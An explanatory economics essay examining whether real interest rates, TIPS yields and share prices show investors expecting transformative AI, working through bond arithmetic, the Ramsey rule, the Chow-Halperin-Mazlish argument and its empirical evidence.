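# Do Bond and Share Prices Reflect Expected Productivity Gains from AI?

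## What do bond yields and share prices measure?

Artificial intelligence may let people produce much more in each hour of work, but economists disagree about how much more and how soon. Researchers can learn what people expect by asking them or by looking at financial markets, where investors back their expectations with money. If investors thought that AI would soon make the economy far richer, interest rates on long-term government bonds should reflect this, because a richer future changes how much people want to save and borrow now. Share prices should reflect it too, because a share is a claim on future profits. But both also depend on much besides expected growth, and much of the disagreement over what markets expect from AI is about how to separate out those other influences.

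### Bond prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can resell. The US Treasury borrows by selling bonds that promise fixed payments on fixed dates, and whoever owns the bond on those dates collects the money. Take the simplest kind, which pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then. An investor who buys it for $61.39 earns 5% a year, because $61.39 growing at 5% for ten years comes to $100. That 5% is the bond's yield, the yearly return from holding it to the end. For a bond that pays $C_t$ in year $t$ over $T$ years, the price $P$ and the yield $y$ satisfy

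$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+y)^t}$$

The payments never change, so when the price goes up the yield has to go down. "Bonds fell" and "yields rose" describe the same event. The effect is larger the longer the buyer has to wait: if yields go from 4% to 5%, the ten-year bond above loses about 9% of its value, and a thirty-year bond of the same kind loses about 25%. (Traders count such moves in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this one is 100 basis points.)

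The yield on an ordinary Treasury bond is a nominal yield, which measures the return in dollars without adjusting for inflation. The Treasury also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is a real yield, or the return on top of inflation. The difference between the nominal yield and the TIPS yield at the same maturity is breakeven inflation, the inflation rate at which the two bonds would earn the same return.

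On 4 December 2026 the ten-year nominal Treasury yield was 5.01% and the ten-year real (TIPS) yield was 2.90%, which leaves breakeven inflation of 2.11% (Federal Reserve data, tabulated in Vizer 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield History*). The nominal yield was similar in June 2006, at 5.15%, but the real yield was lower, at 2.54%, and breakeven inflation was higher, at 2.61%. If expected growth affects bond yields at all, it should mainly affect the real yield, which is why so much of the argument about AI concerns TIPS.

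Yields at different maturities also show roughly when investors expect interest rates to change. The Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) listed the ten-year TIPS yield on 4 August 2026 at 2.40% and the twenty-year at 2.75%. For a bond to average 2.75% over twenty years when the first ten pay 2.40%, the second ten have to pay about 3.1%. This implied rate for a future period is called a forward rate, and it is approximate here because these bonds pay interest before they mature. Forward rates are useful for studying AI because its largest effects may be a decade or more away, while a ten-year yield averages near and distant years together and leaves out everything after the tenth.

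### The parts of a yield

Suppose an investor has money to put away for ten years. She can buy a ten-year bond, or she can buy a one-year bond and put the proceeds into a new one each year. The second plan earns whatever short-term rates turn out to be. The first locks in a return but exposes her to losses if she has to sell early after yields have risen, so she will usually want something extra for it. Economists call that extra the term premium. It gives the identity on which most of the later arguments depend:

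**nominal yield = average expected real short rate + expected inflation + term premium**

Each expectation is an average over the life of the bond. The "real short rate" is the interest rate on short-term loans after inflation, and the central bank strongly influences it from year to year. The equation holds by construction, because the term premium is defined as whatever is left of the yield after subtracting the two expectations.

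Only the yield, on the left-hand side, is observable. Economists use surveys and statistical models to estimate the average short rate that investors expect between now and 2036, then subtract it from the yield to get the term premium. Any error in the estimated rate therefore produces an equal and opposite error in the term premium. These errors can be large enough to matter. When the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the ten-year yield in October 2026, they differed over how much the term premium had contributed to that year's rise (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026).

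TIPS yields strip out inflation, but a ten-year TIPS still ties money up for ten years and carries a term premium. TIPS are also harder to trade in bulk than ordinary Treasuries, so investors may want a slightly higher yield. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *10-Year Breakeven Inflation Rate* describes the breakeven as what market participants expect inflation to average over ten years, which is a fair first approximation. More precisely, the breakeven is expected inflation plus a premium for the risk of being wrong about inflation, minus any extra yield investors get because TIPS are harder to trade.

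Each of these parts can move without any news about AI. A central bank that decides to fight inflation harder raises the expected path of short rates. An oil shock raises expected inflation. If the government borrows more, investors may want a higher term premium to hold the extra bonds, and if they become fearful, they may accept a lower one. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) recorded an example of the latter in October, when the US term premium eased as investors moved out of falling technology shares and into bonds. Yields fall in such an episode because investors want a safe place for their money. The fall alone is therefore poor evidence that they have become more pessimistic about growth over the next ten years, although they may have.

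### Share prices

A share entitles its owner to a part of whatever the company pays out, for as long as the company lasts. Its price is the present value of those payouts, which means each future payment reduced by a discount rate to allow for the wait and the risk. If payouts grow at a constant rate $g$ forever and investors discount them at $r$, the sum collapses to a short formula:

$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

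where $D$ is next year's payout. With $D$ at $4, a discount rate of 7% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $100. Raise expected growth to 3.5% and leave the rest alone, and it is worth about $114.

But the discount rate may not stay fixed. Part of it is the real interest rate, which in standard theory rises when the whole economy grows faster. If the discount rate also rises by half a point, the share goes back to $100. If it rises by a full point, the share falls to about $89, even though investors expect higher profits than before. Faster growth therefore raises share prices through expected profits and lowers them through the discount rate. The second effect applies to the market as a whole, but much less to a single company expected to outgrow the economy, because that company's prospects hardly affect interest rates.

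Share prices can also rise without faster productivity growth. Payouts come from profits, and profits can rise because the economy produces more or because owners keep a larger part of what it already produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows both happening. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of output in the US nonfarm business sector, the lowest percentage since the series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations were 18.7% higher than a year before, while output per hour in the nonfarm business sector had grown by 2.4%. An investor could therefore have been right to pay more for shares that year without expecting unusual productivity growth.

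### How fast productivity is growing

That 2.4% is growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which is what "productivity" usually means in the news. Economists also use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, including machines and buildings. The distinction matters for AI because a company that fills its offices with expensive new equipment will probably get more output per hour even if the equipment is ordinary. Economists use total factor productivity to try to remove that effect and isolate the gain in efficiency.

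The latest official figures, published on 8 December 2026, show that labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020 and up from a first estimate of 3.6%. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) traces the revision to a large upgrade in measured economic growth and notes that the series is volatile from quarter to quarter. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) attributes this volatility to the way statisticians build output per hour from separate data on spending, prices and hours, each of which is open to error and later revision.

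Longer periods are more informative than a single quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that labour productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Klein wrote in August, before the strong third quarter, that the excitement was more about expectations than about anything visible in the hard data. One good quarter doesn't overturn that. If markets are pricing in large gains from AI, most of those gains have yet to happen.

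Small differences in these rates have large effects over time. The table compares the long-run average of 2.2% a year with rates half a point and three points higher.

| Yearly growth in output per hour | Level after 20 years (today = 100) | Gain over the 2.2% path | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 155 | – | 32 |
| 2.7% | 170 | 10% | 26 |
| 5.2% | 276 | 78% | 14 |

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would be a good result for an ordinary technology, and after twenty years it would leave the country about a tenth richer than it would otherwise have been. Three extra points a year for that long would be far outside US experience.

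### A boom or a transformation

Some researchers consider gains much larger than any in that table. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with Beckworth (2026), *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia who works on AI and interest rates, gave the usual benchmark as growth about ten times faster than now, or roughly 30% a year. This is growth in total output rather than output per hour, but the difference hardly matters at such speeds. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years and is about 190 times as large after twenty.

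The late 1990s are the natural comparison for a more ordinary boom. Computers and the internet spread, investment surged, and Halperin recalls that US growth reached about 4%. He finds it entirely plausible that AI will bring a similar boom, in which AI companies make a lot of money but growth never comes near 30%.

A market can price the first of these two cases and not the second. Shares in AI companies can rightly be expensive even if growth only rises from 2% to 3%. The second case would also be easier to see in interest rates. Halperin argues that growth of 30%, or even 10%, would move long-term rates so far that nobody could miss it, while growth of 5% would be astounding by historical standards but still hard to read from rates. He points out that long-term rates have risen by some three or four percentage points since their pandemic low, probably because of monetary policy and inflation.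 The effect of moderately faster growth would have to be distinguished from swings of that size.

A single price also cannot show the range of outcomes that investors consider possible. Suppose investors see a 5% chance of 30% growth next year and a 95% chance of 2%. Their average forecast is 3.4%, the same as that of investors who are certain of 3.4% growth and do not expect transformative AI. An observer could distinguish the two groups only by using prices that respond differently to extreme outcomes.

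### Beliefs and attitudes to risk

The efficient market hypothesis is the main reason to take market prices seriously as forecasts. It holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market by trading on what is publicly known. If a share is worth $120 on the evidence and sells for $100, anyone who notices can profit by buying it, and the buying pushes the price up until the profit is gone. The people with the most knowledge and confidence trade the most, so a price can combine scattered information that no single forecaster has. This process works less well when the payoff is decades away, because a trader who is right about 2045 may run out of money or patience long before then.

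An episode from February 2026 shows how hard it is to judge whether markets are efficient. The research firm Citrini published an essay, written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI replaces office workers and consumer spending collapses. Share prices fell at about the same time, though Beckworth says only that the timing lines up. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though he doubted that the essay's economics made sense. If the essay did cause the fall, the episode could equally be evidence against efficiency, because a piece of fiction with few new facts should not move a market whose prices already reflect the known facts.

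Even a perfectly efficient price reflects both how likely people think an outcome is and how much an extra dollar would be worth to them if it happened. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if transformative AI arrives next year, and everyone puts the chance at 10%. If they expect AI to make everyone rich, an extra dollar would be worth less to them in that world, perhaps half as much as it is now. They would then pay only about 5 cents for the ticket, and an observer who read the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that they put the chance at 5%. If they instead expect AI to take their jobs and leave the gains to others, a dollar would be worth more to them in that world. They might then pay 15 or 20 cents for the ticket as a kind of insurance, three or four times as much as in the first case, even though they still put the chance at 10%.

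## Does expected growth raise real interest rates?

In standard economic theory, expected growth raises real interest rates for two reasons. People who expect to be richer save less, and firms that expect better returns borrow more to invest. Both changes make loans scarcer, so the real interest rate rises. Economists mostly failed to find this pattern in historical data until some of them changed how they measured real interest rates.

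### Why people who expect to be richer save less

Suppose someone spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year, 30% more. An extra dollar matters more to her now than it will next year, because by then she will already have bought the things she wants most. Economists call the value of a little extra consumption its marginal utility, and they nearly always assume that it falls as consumption rises. In the simplest case, marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption, so an extra dollar next year is worth 1/1.30 of an extra dollar today, or about 77 cents. She would therefore want at least $1.30 back for every dollar she saved. If she is also slightly impatient, and values next year 1% less just because it is later, she would want about $1.31. At any real interest rate below about 31%, she would rather borrow than save.

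Everybody else in this economy is in the same position, and they can't all borrow, because every loan needs a lender. The rate has to rise until people are content with what there is to consume in each year. Halperin gave a shorter version to Benzell and Fradkin, in *Basil Halperin*, a podcast interview: if you knew you were going to be super rich next year, you would have no reason to save today. (He seems to half live by this. He told them that he puts only enough into his retirement account to get the matching funds.)

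In symbols, saving one unit of consumption this year costs $u'(C_t)$, the marginal utility of consumption now. Next year it brings back $1+r_t$ units, each worth $u'(C_{t+1})$, and the saver multiplies that by a factor $\beta$ slightly below one because she is impatient. She stops adjusting her saving when the loss equals the expected gain:

$$u'(C_t) = \beta\,(1+r_t)\,E_t\left[u'(C_{t+1})\right]$$

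Economists call this the Euler equation. Suppose for now that the future is certain, that consumption grows at rate $g$, and that marginal utility is $C^{-1/\sigma}$. The equation then becomes $1+r = (1+g)^{1/\sigma}/\beta$. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small, gives the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rate of impatience, and $r$ and $g$ cover the same years. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. The lower $\sigma$ is, the more people prefer steady consumption, and the larger the return they need to accept consumption that rises steeply over time.

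*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) is the best-known application to AI. It sets $\sigma$ to 1 and $\rho$, the rate of impatience, to 1%. Consumption growth of 1% per person then gives a real rate of 2%, not far from the rate in advanced economies at the time, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The table keeps $\rho$ at 1% and varies $\sigma$ and consumption growth.

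| Growth in consumption per person | Real rate if σ = 0.5 | Real rate if σ = 1 | Real rate if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

The real rate rises with growth in every column, but by very different amounts. Economists usually put $\sigma$ between 0.2 and 2, though Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1 from mortgage data. An extra percentage point of growth raises the real rate by five points if $\sigma$ is 0.2 and by half a point if it is 2. Inferring a growth forecast from a bond yield therefore requires first choosing a value of $\sigma$ from that range.

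It also matters whose expectations $g$ stands for, since people disagree about AI. Halperin says in the interview that asset prices behave roughly like an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, so a few convinced researchers with modest savings would hardly move prices. Because $g$ is growth in consumption, faster growth in output per hour raises $g$ only to the extent that people expect to consume the proceeds.

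The Ramsey rule unrealistically treats the whole economy as a single household that lives forever, so Chow and colleagues also consider the usual alternatives. When people can't insure themselves against losing their income, they save more as a buffer. In the simplest model of this, the real rate is lower by a constant amount but responds to growth exactly as before. In models with overlapping generations, the response is also the same, but the constant is different. The algebra is more complicated when a household's own risks rise and fall with the economy. According to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a model with very unequal households can even combine faster growth with a lower rate.

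### Uncertain growth

Suppose the saver no longer knows what next year will bring, and AI is equally likely to double her consumption or halve it. Her consumption will rise by 25% on average. But an extra dollar next year will be worth half as much to her as a dollar today if her consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves, or 1.25 times as much on average. She will therefore want to save more at any real interest rate above about −19%.

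If growth follows a bell curve (strictly, if the logarithm of consumption does), the Ramsey rule gains one more term:

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma} - \frac{\text{Var}}{2\sigma^2}$$

Var is the variance of growth. In ordinary times this term is tiny. With a standard deviation of two percentage points and $\sigma$ at 1, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. If news about AI raised mean growth from 2% to 4% and widened the standard deviation to 20 points, the two effects would cancel with $\sigma$ at 1, and the real rate would stay at about 3%. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the rate would fall from about 5% to 1%, even though investors had become more optimistic on average.

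In their interview, Fradkin told Halperin that he found it hard to imagine investors who foresee only riches or extinction, and that he thought people facing so much uncertainty would save as a precaution. His view fits the formula only if some of the outcomes are bad. If the only question is whether AI will make people slightly richer or vastly richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them in every case, and the rate has to rise however wide the range is. A real chance of being poorer, for instance because AI takes the saver's job, pushes the rate down.

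### The risk of extinction

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone, and this possibility pushes up the real interest rate because a bond is worth nothing to its owner if nobody is left alive. If humanity survives each year with probability $s$, then $\beta$ in the Euler equation becomes $s\beta$, so a lower chance of survival has exactly the same effect as greater impatience. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to $\rho$, and therefore to the real rate, whatever $\sigma$ is.

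A high real rate could therefore reflect fast expected growth, a risk of extinction, or both. With $\sigma$ at 1 and impatience at 1%, a rate of 12% would fit either growth of 11% with no risk of extinction or growth of 1% with a yearly extinction risk a little under 10%.

Fear of a smaller catastrophe, such as a depression or a war, lowers yields by contrast, because most people would survive it poorer than before and so want to hold safe bonds. Investors who worry about AI could therefore push real rates in either direction, depending on whether they expect to survive.

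Chow and colleagues collect some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, also in Malawi, people who learned that they would probably live longer than they had thought invested more in farming and livestock. In the United States, people who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. All of these cases concern a person's own death, in a world that carries on. Chow and colleagues accept that lower saving by individuals need not raise interest rates for the whole economy.

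### Firms' demand for capital

The other reason for rates to rise is that firms want to borrow more. Suppose a machine costs $100, earns $10 a year and loses $6 a year to wear, for a net return of 4%. If the real interest rate is also 4%, a firm has no reason to buy another. If AI then raises the machine's earnings to $12, its return is 6%, and the firm profits by borrowing at 4% to buy more. When many firms do this, they bid up the rate.

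Federal Reserve Governor Barr combined the two arguments in a speech quoted in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). He argued that businesses would invest heavily to take advantage of AI and that households might save less because they expected higher lifetime earnings. Both would raise r-star, the neutral real short-term rate, which neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Barr had already raised his own estimate of r-star modestly because of higher productivity. The economist Tyler Cowen also emphasizes investment, and predicts that real rates will rise in a true AI boom. He calls this prediction counterintuitive because real rates had been falling for four decades while the world got richer. The conventional explanation for that decline is that wealth makes lending safer and saving more plentiful, but Cowen expects spending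 on chips and other equipment to outweigh these effects.

The effect of investment on real rates need not last, though. Each new machine tends to add less output than the one before, so the return on the next machine falls back towards the interest rate as firms build. In the textbook growth model, a one-time improvement in technology raises the real rate only until the capital stock has caught up. The rate then returns to $\rho + g/\sigma$, and stays higher only if growth does. A few years of rapid data-centre building could therefore raise five-year real yields without anyone expecting permanently faster growth, but it should have much less effect on forward rates for the 2040s.

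News of better technology can also delay investment. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, cite Chetty's work on projects that are uncertain and hard to undo. Firms that expect better technology soon, but don't know which kind, may hold off on building anything. Their demand for funds then falls, which can lower long-term rates.

Less saving and more investment demand both raise the rate, but less saving reduces the amount invested while more demand increases it. Benzell told Halperin that he had once worried about an extreme case, in which people anticipating AI save so little that the economy can't fund the investment its growth depends on. Rates plummeted while he worked on the idea, so he started looking for ways that very good AI could coexist with low rates. In one, a kind of labour can be reproduced without limit, but the gains go to some scarce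 human factor. In another, AI takes over at least half of all jobs, but the savings of a growing Asian middle class are large enough to fund a great deal of automation before rates move much. Halperin replied that AI is a big deal in these scenarios, but that they still fall short of the 30% growth his paper is about. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it leaves the argument weaker for an ordinary AI boom, where a normal-sized shift in saving could cancel the effect of growth.

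### When richer people would not save less

The saving side of the argument depends on an extra dollar being worth less to people once they are richer. Chow and colleagues concede that this could fail in two ways.

First, expected growth may raise real interest rates less if people care about how their consumption compares with others'. In the extreme case, people care only about the gap between their own consumption and the average. If AI makes everybody richer together, nobody gets ahead of anyone else, so nobody has a reason to save less and the real rate does not react to growth. Few people are that competitive, and if they care even partly about their own consumption itself, growth still raises the real rate somewhat.

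The other exception, new products, has attracted more discussion. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society with a single consumption good, the horse. Someone who owns a thousand horses gets very little from one more and would see no point in saving for a richer future. She might save if she knew that the future would bring antibiotics and air travel. Growth models typically treat getting more of the old goods and getting new ones as the same thing, according to Trammell's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). If they differ, marginal utility can stay high as consumption grows, and people may keep saving a lot.

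Decker made this argument against Chow and colleagues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, which Marginal Revolution carried in January 2025. Television sets have become cheaper and much better. Decker asks the reader to imagine goods that stay the same price but greatly improve in quality. A dollar would then buy more enjoyment later than it does now, so people would want to save more. On this view, falling interest rates and high saving could be the sign that AGI (artificial general intelligence) is coming.

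A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gave what is probably the best reply. New goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility as people got richer, but they haven't reversed it, and the commenter expected the same of AI-driven growth. If so, low interest rates are still some evidence, though not proof, that most investors don't expect AGI soon. Another commenter suggested longer life as an exception, and the first agreed that it could be one, depending on its price.

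Longer life does seem the most promising case for Decker. His argument requires new products so good and so expensive that someone several times richer than today would still be short of money for them. An extra century of life might meet that standard, though a better television wouldn't. Investors would also have to foresee such products and save for them now. Both exceptions concern only growth, so the risk of extinction would still raise the real rate under either of them.

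### What older studies found

By the 2010s real interest rates were negative in the United States, and a popular explanation was that productivity growth had slowed, as the Cleveland Fed's *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run* recounts. But Lunsford and West (2019) found no positive correlation between real rates and productivity in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, which tested more than 30 variables on annual data, mostly from 1890 to 2016. They did find that real rates moved with the age structure of the population roughly as theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi list Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Borio and colleagues (2017) and Rogoff and colleagues (2024) among the studies that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates.

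One difficulty is that over a few years, causation runs from real interest rates to growth. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, the real rate rises because prices and wages adjust slowly, and spending falls. High real rates then coincide with low growth because they cause it. Averaging over decades helps, but perhaps less than hoped. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, argues that people base their inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and that monetary policy reacting to those expectations moves real rates for very long periods, independently of growth.

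Chow and colleagues put much of the blame on measurement. Nearly all historical bonds are nominal, so a researcher has to estimate what inflation investors expected and subtract it. The usual method, which Chow and colleagues attribute to Lunsford and West among others, is to extrapolate from past inflation. In September 2023, when US inflation was falling fast, this method would have predicted 3.7% inflation for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. That error of one percentage point in the real rate is larger than the whole increase in US labour productivity growth since 2019.

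Default risk is the other problem. Governments pay more to borrow when lenders fear default, which tends to happen in wars and crises, when growth prospects are poor. In one long series of historical bond yields, measured real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders were charging for this risk.

If the errors in estimated inflation are random, they make the link between growth and real rates harder to detect but don't reverse it. Default risk can make a positive link look negative, because it raises yields just when growth looks bad. But default risk does little to explain Lunsford and West's result, since they studied safe rates in a single country. Their finding remains a problem for the theory, though 126 years of data from one country contain few long swings in productivity growth.

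### A test with inflation-linked bonds

Chow and colleagues measure the real rate in two ways. The first uses the yields of inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. This method requires no estimate of inflation, although the yields still contain a term premium. The second takes ten-year nominal yields and subtracts the ten-year inflation forecasts collected by the survey firm Consensus Economics, whose data cover 89 countries over about 30 years. The ten-year growth forecasts come from the same surveys.

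Chow and colleagues remove default risk using the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a government defaults. They convert each price into a yearly probability of default, assuming that lenders would recover 60% of their money, and subtract that probability from the yield. This correction looks too large. A swap price of 1% a year implies a default probability of more than 2% a year, but a lender who gets 60% back loses only about 1% a year on average. They report that the results keep their sign and stay significant when they subtract the swap price itself, so the choice probably affects the size of their estimates more than the direction.

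They then measure how much the real rate changes when forecasters revise their growth forecasts. The table gives the percentage-point change in the ten-year real rate associated with a one-point rise in expected growth.

| Change measured over | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Nominal yield minus forecast inflation, consumption growth | Nominal yield minus forecast inflation, GDP growth |
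|---|---|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All twelve estimates are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. They average 0.53, so when expected growth is one percentage point higher, the real rate tends to be about half a point higher. Under the Ramsey rule, this would imply a $\sigma$ near 1.9, at the high end of what economists usually assume. Chow and colleagues rightly put little weight on the exact figure, because it varies so much from cell to cell. When they compared the levels of the two variables instead of their changes, the link was again positive, at 0.60 to 0.65 for inflation-linked bonds and 0.19 for the larger sample, which includes many emerging economies where default and inflation risk are harder to strip out.

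However, growth forecasts explain only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rates in the regressions behind the table. The fit is best for changes over five years, which is long enough for short-lived noise to average out. A positive link this weak is compatible with many of the older null results, because a researcher with data from one country and a poor measure of expected inflation could easily miss it.

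The same paper compares real yields with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields came before faster growth, but this evidence is suggestive at best. The US series starts in 1999 and the data end in 2022, so the ten-year windows overlap heavily and contain only two separate decades. Over the same years, populations aged, retirements lengthened and capital moved more freely between countries. Any of these changes could have affected both growth and real rates.

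This evidence doesn't establish that higher expected growth causes higher real rates, although the abstract of the 2023 paper says it does. The two could move together because forecasters and bond traders read the same news, or because forecasters can see bond yields when they fill in the survey. To test for causation, Chow and colleagues planned to use announcements of new patents, which might raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The 2023 draft describes this plan but gives no results, only the words "In progress". Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 version and describe its finding as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth.

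If the average estimate is roughly right, an AI boom that added half a point to expected growth for a decade would raise the ten-year real yield by about a quarter of a point. The ten-year TIPS yield rose by twice that between early August and early December 2026. Three extra points of growth would add about 1.6 points to the yield, which would be much easier to notice. The estimate is of little use for growth of 30%, because Chow and colleagues excluded from their main regressions any case in which forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a point between surveys. Only theory supports the prediction that growth that fast would bring a very high real rate.

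## Do long-term real yields rule out transformative AI in the near future?

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this theory to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Their forum post, *AGI and the EMH* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis), considers two extreme outcomes, growth of 30% a year and human extinction. Either prospect should raise long-term real interest rates sharply, but rates were low. The US thirty-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. So either transformative AI was probably decades away, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

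### How high yields should have been

To estimate how far real yields would rise, the post puts Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI into the Euler equation. Cotra compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computing the human brain does, and by 2022 her median date for transformative AI was 2040. Chow and colleagues converted her forecast into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. In their model, transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth from 1.8% to 30%.

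With these numbers the thirty-year real yield should have been 5.9%, against 2.8% in the same model with no chance of transformative AI. The odds of extinction hardly matter. Moving them from 0% to 100% only takes the yield from 5.8% to 6.3%. Timing matters a great deal more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
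| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Real rates in the post's data had never been above 5%, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, though they were more careful about longer horizons. They also acknowledged that the model predicts a yield of 2.8% without any AI, when the actual yield was 1.6%. They therefore relied on the differences in the table, but using those differences requires knowing what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody observes.

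### Yields and forecasts since 2023

Long real yields have risen a good deal since then. When Halperin spoke to Beckworth on 31 March 2026, the thirty-year real yield was 2.75%, which he described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought it was nothing like what it would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe. The Federal Reserve put the yield at 2.96% on 4 August. The ten-year real yield then rose another half a percentage point by 4 December, so the thirty-year yield was probably between 3% and 3.5% by then.

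Expert forecasts have moved much further. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, machine learning researchers gave a median date of around 2059 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg reported the same month that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%.

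The bond argument is about growth, but these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so an investor could accept them all and still expect shortages of power and chips, regulation or slow adoption to keep growth at 4% or 5% for years. But if such AI raised growth to 30% soon after it arrived, the forecasts and the yields could not both be right.

### What the thirty-year yield can exclude

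A simpler case than the post's (an original calculation, not one of theirs) shows how much a given belief should move the yield. Keep impatience at 1%, $\sigma$ at 1 and growth at 2%, so that real yields start at 3%. Now suppose investors see a probability $p$ that growth jumps to 30% after year 10 and stays there. With continuously compounded rates, a bond that pays $100 after inflation in thirty years is worth

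$$P = 100\,e^{-0.03\times 30}\left[(1-p) + p\,e^{-0.28\times 20}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets covers the futures in which nothing happens, where the bond is worth about $41 today. The second covers the boom, with 28 points of extra growth for twenty years. By the time the bond pays out in a boom, its owner is hundreds of times richer than today and hardly notices another $100, so in those futures the bond is worth well under a dollar now. The factor $e^{-5.6}$ is about 0.004, and dropping it leaves a rise in the yield of about

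$$\Delta y \approx -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{30}$$

or 0.7 percentage points for $p$ = 20% and 2.3 points for $p$ = 50%. If the danger is extinction in year 10 instead of a boom, the 0.004 becomes exactly zero and the answer barely changes.

A 50% chance of the boom would raise the thirty-year yield by only 2.3 points, from 3% to 5.3%, whereas certainty would raise it to about 22%. The yield stays much closer to 3% because investors average the bond's possible prices, not its yields, and nearly all of the average price comes from futures without a boom. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether growth in the boom is 30% or 60%.

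The formula also explains the post's most striking number, the 13-point rise in its "50% by 2027" case. That case assumes the same yearly chance continues after 2027, giving about a 98% chance by 2052. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of transforming the economy by 2027, but probably won't do so later if it hasn't by then, should expect a rise closer to 2 points than 13.

The next table adds other maturities, using the same assumptions. Its last row, for comparison, uses the Federal Reserve's figures for 4 August 2026.

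| Belief | Ten-year yield | Thirty-year yield | Forward rate, years 10–20 | Forward rate, years 20–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of 30% growth after year 10 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth after year 10 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| 50% chance of extinction in year 10 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth after year 2 | 8.9% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
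| Actual yields | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

An even chance of 30% growth from about 2028 is the belief that fits real yields worst. If investors held it, the ten-year real yield would be near 9%, but on 4 December it was 2.90%. Uncertainty about what yields would be without AI can't plausibly explain a gap of six points. If prices reflect beliefs in the standard way, the people who own most of the world's wealth give such a boom less than an even chance.

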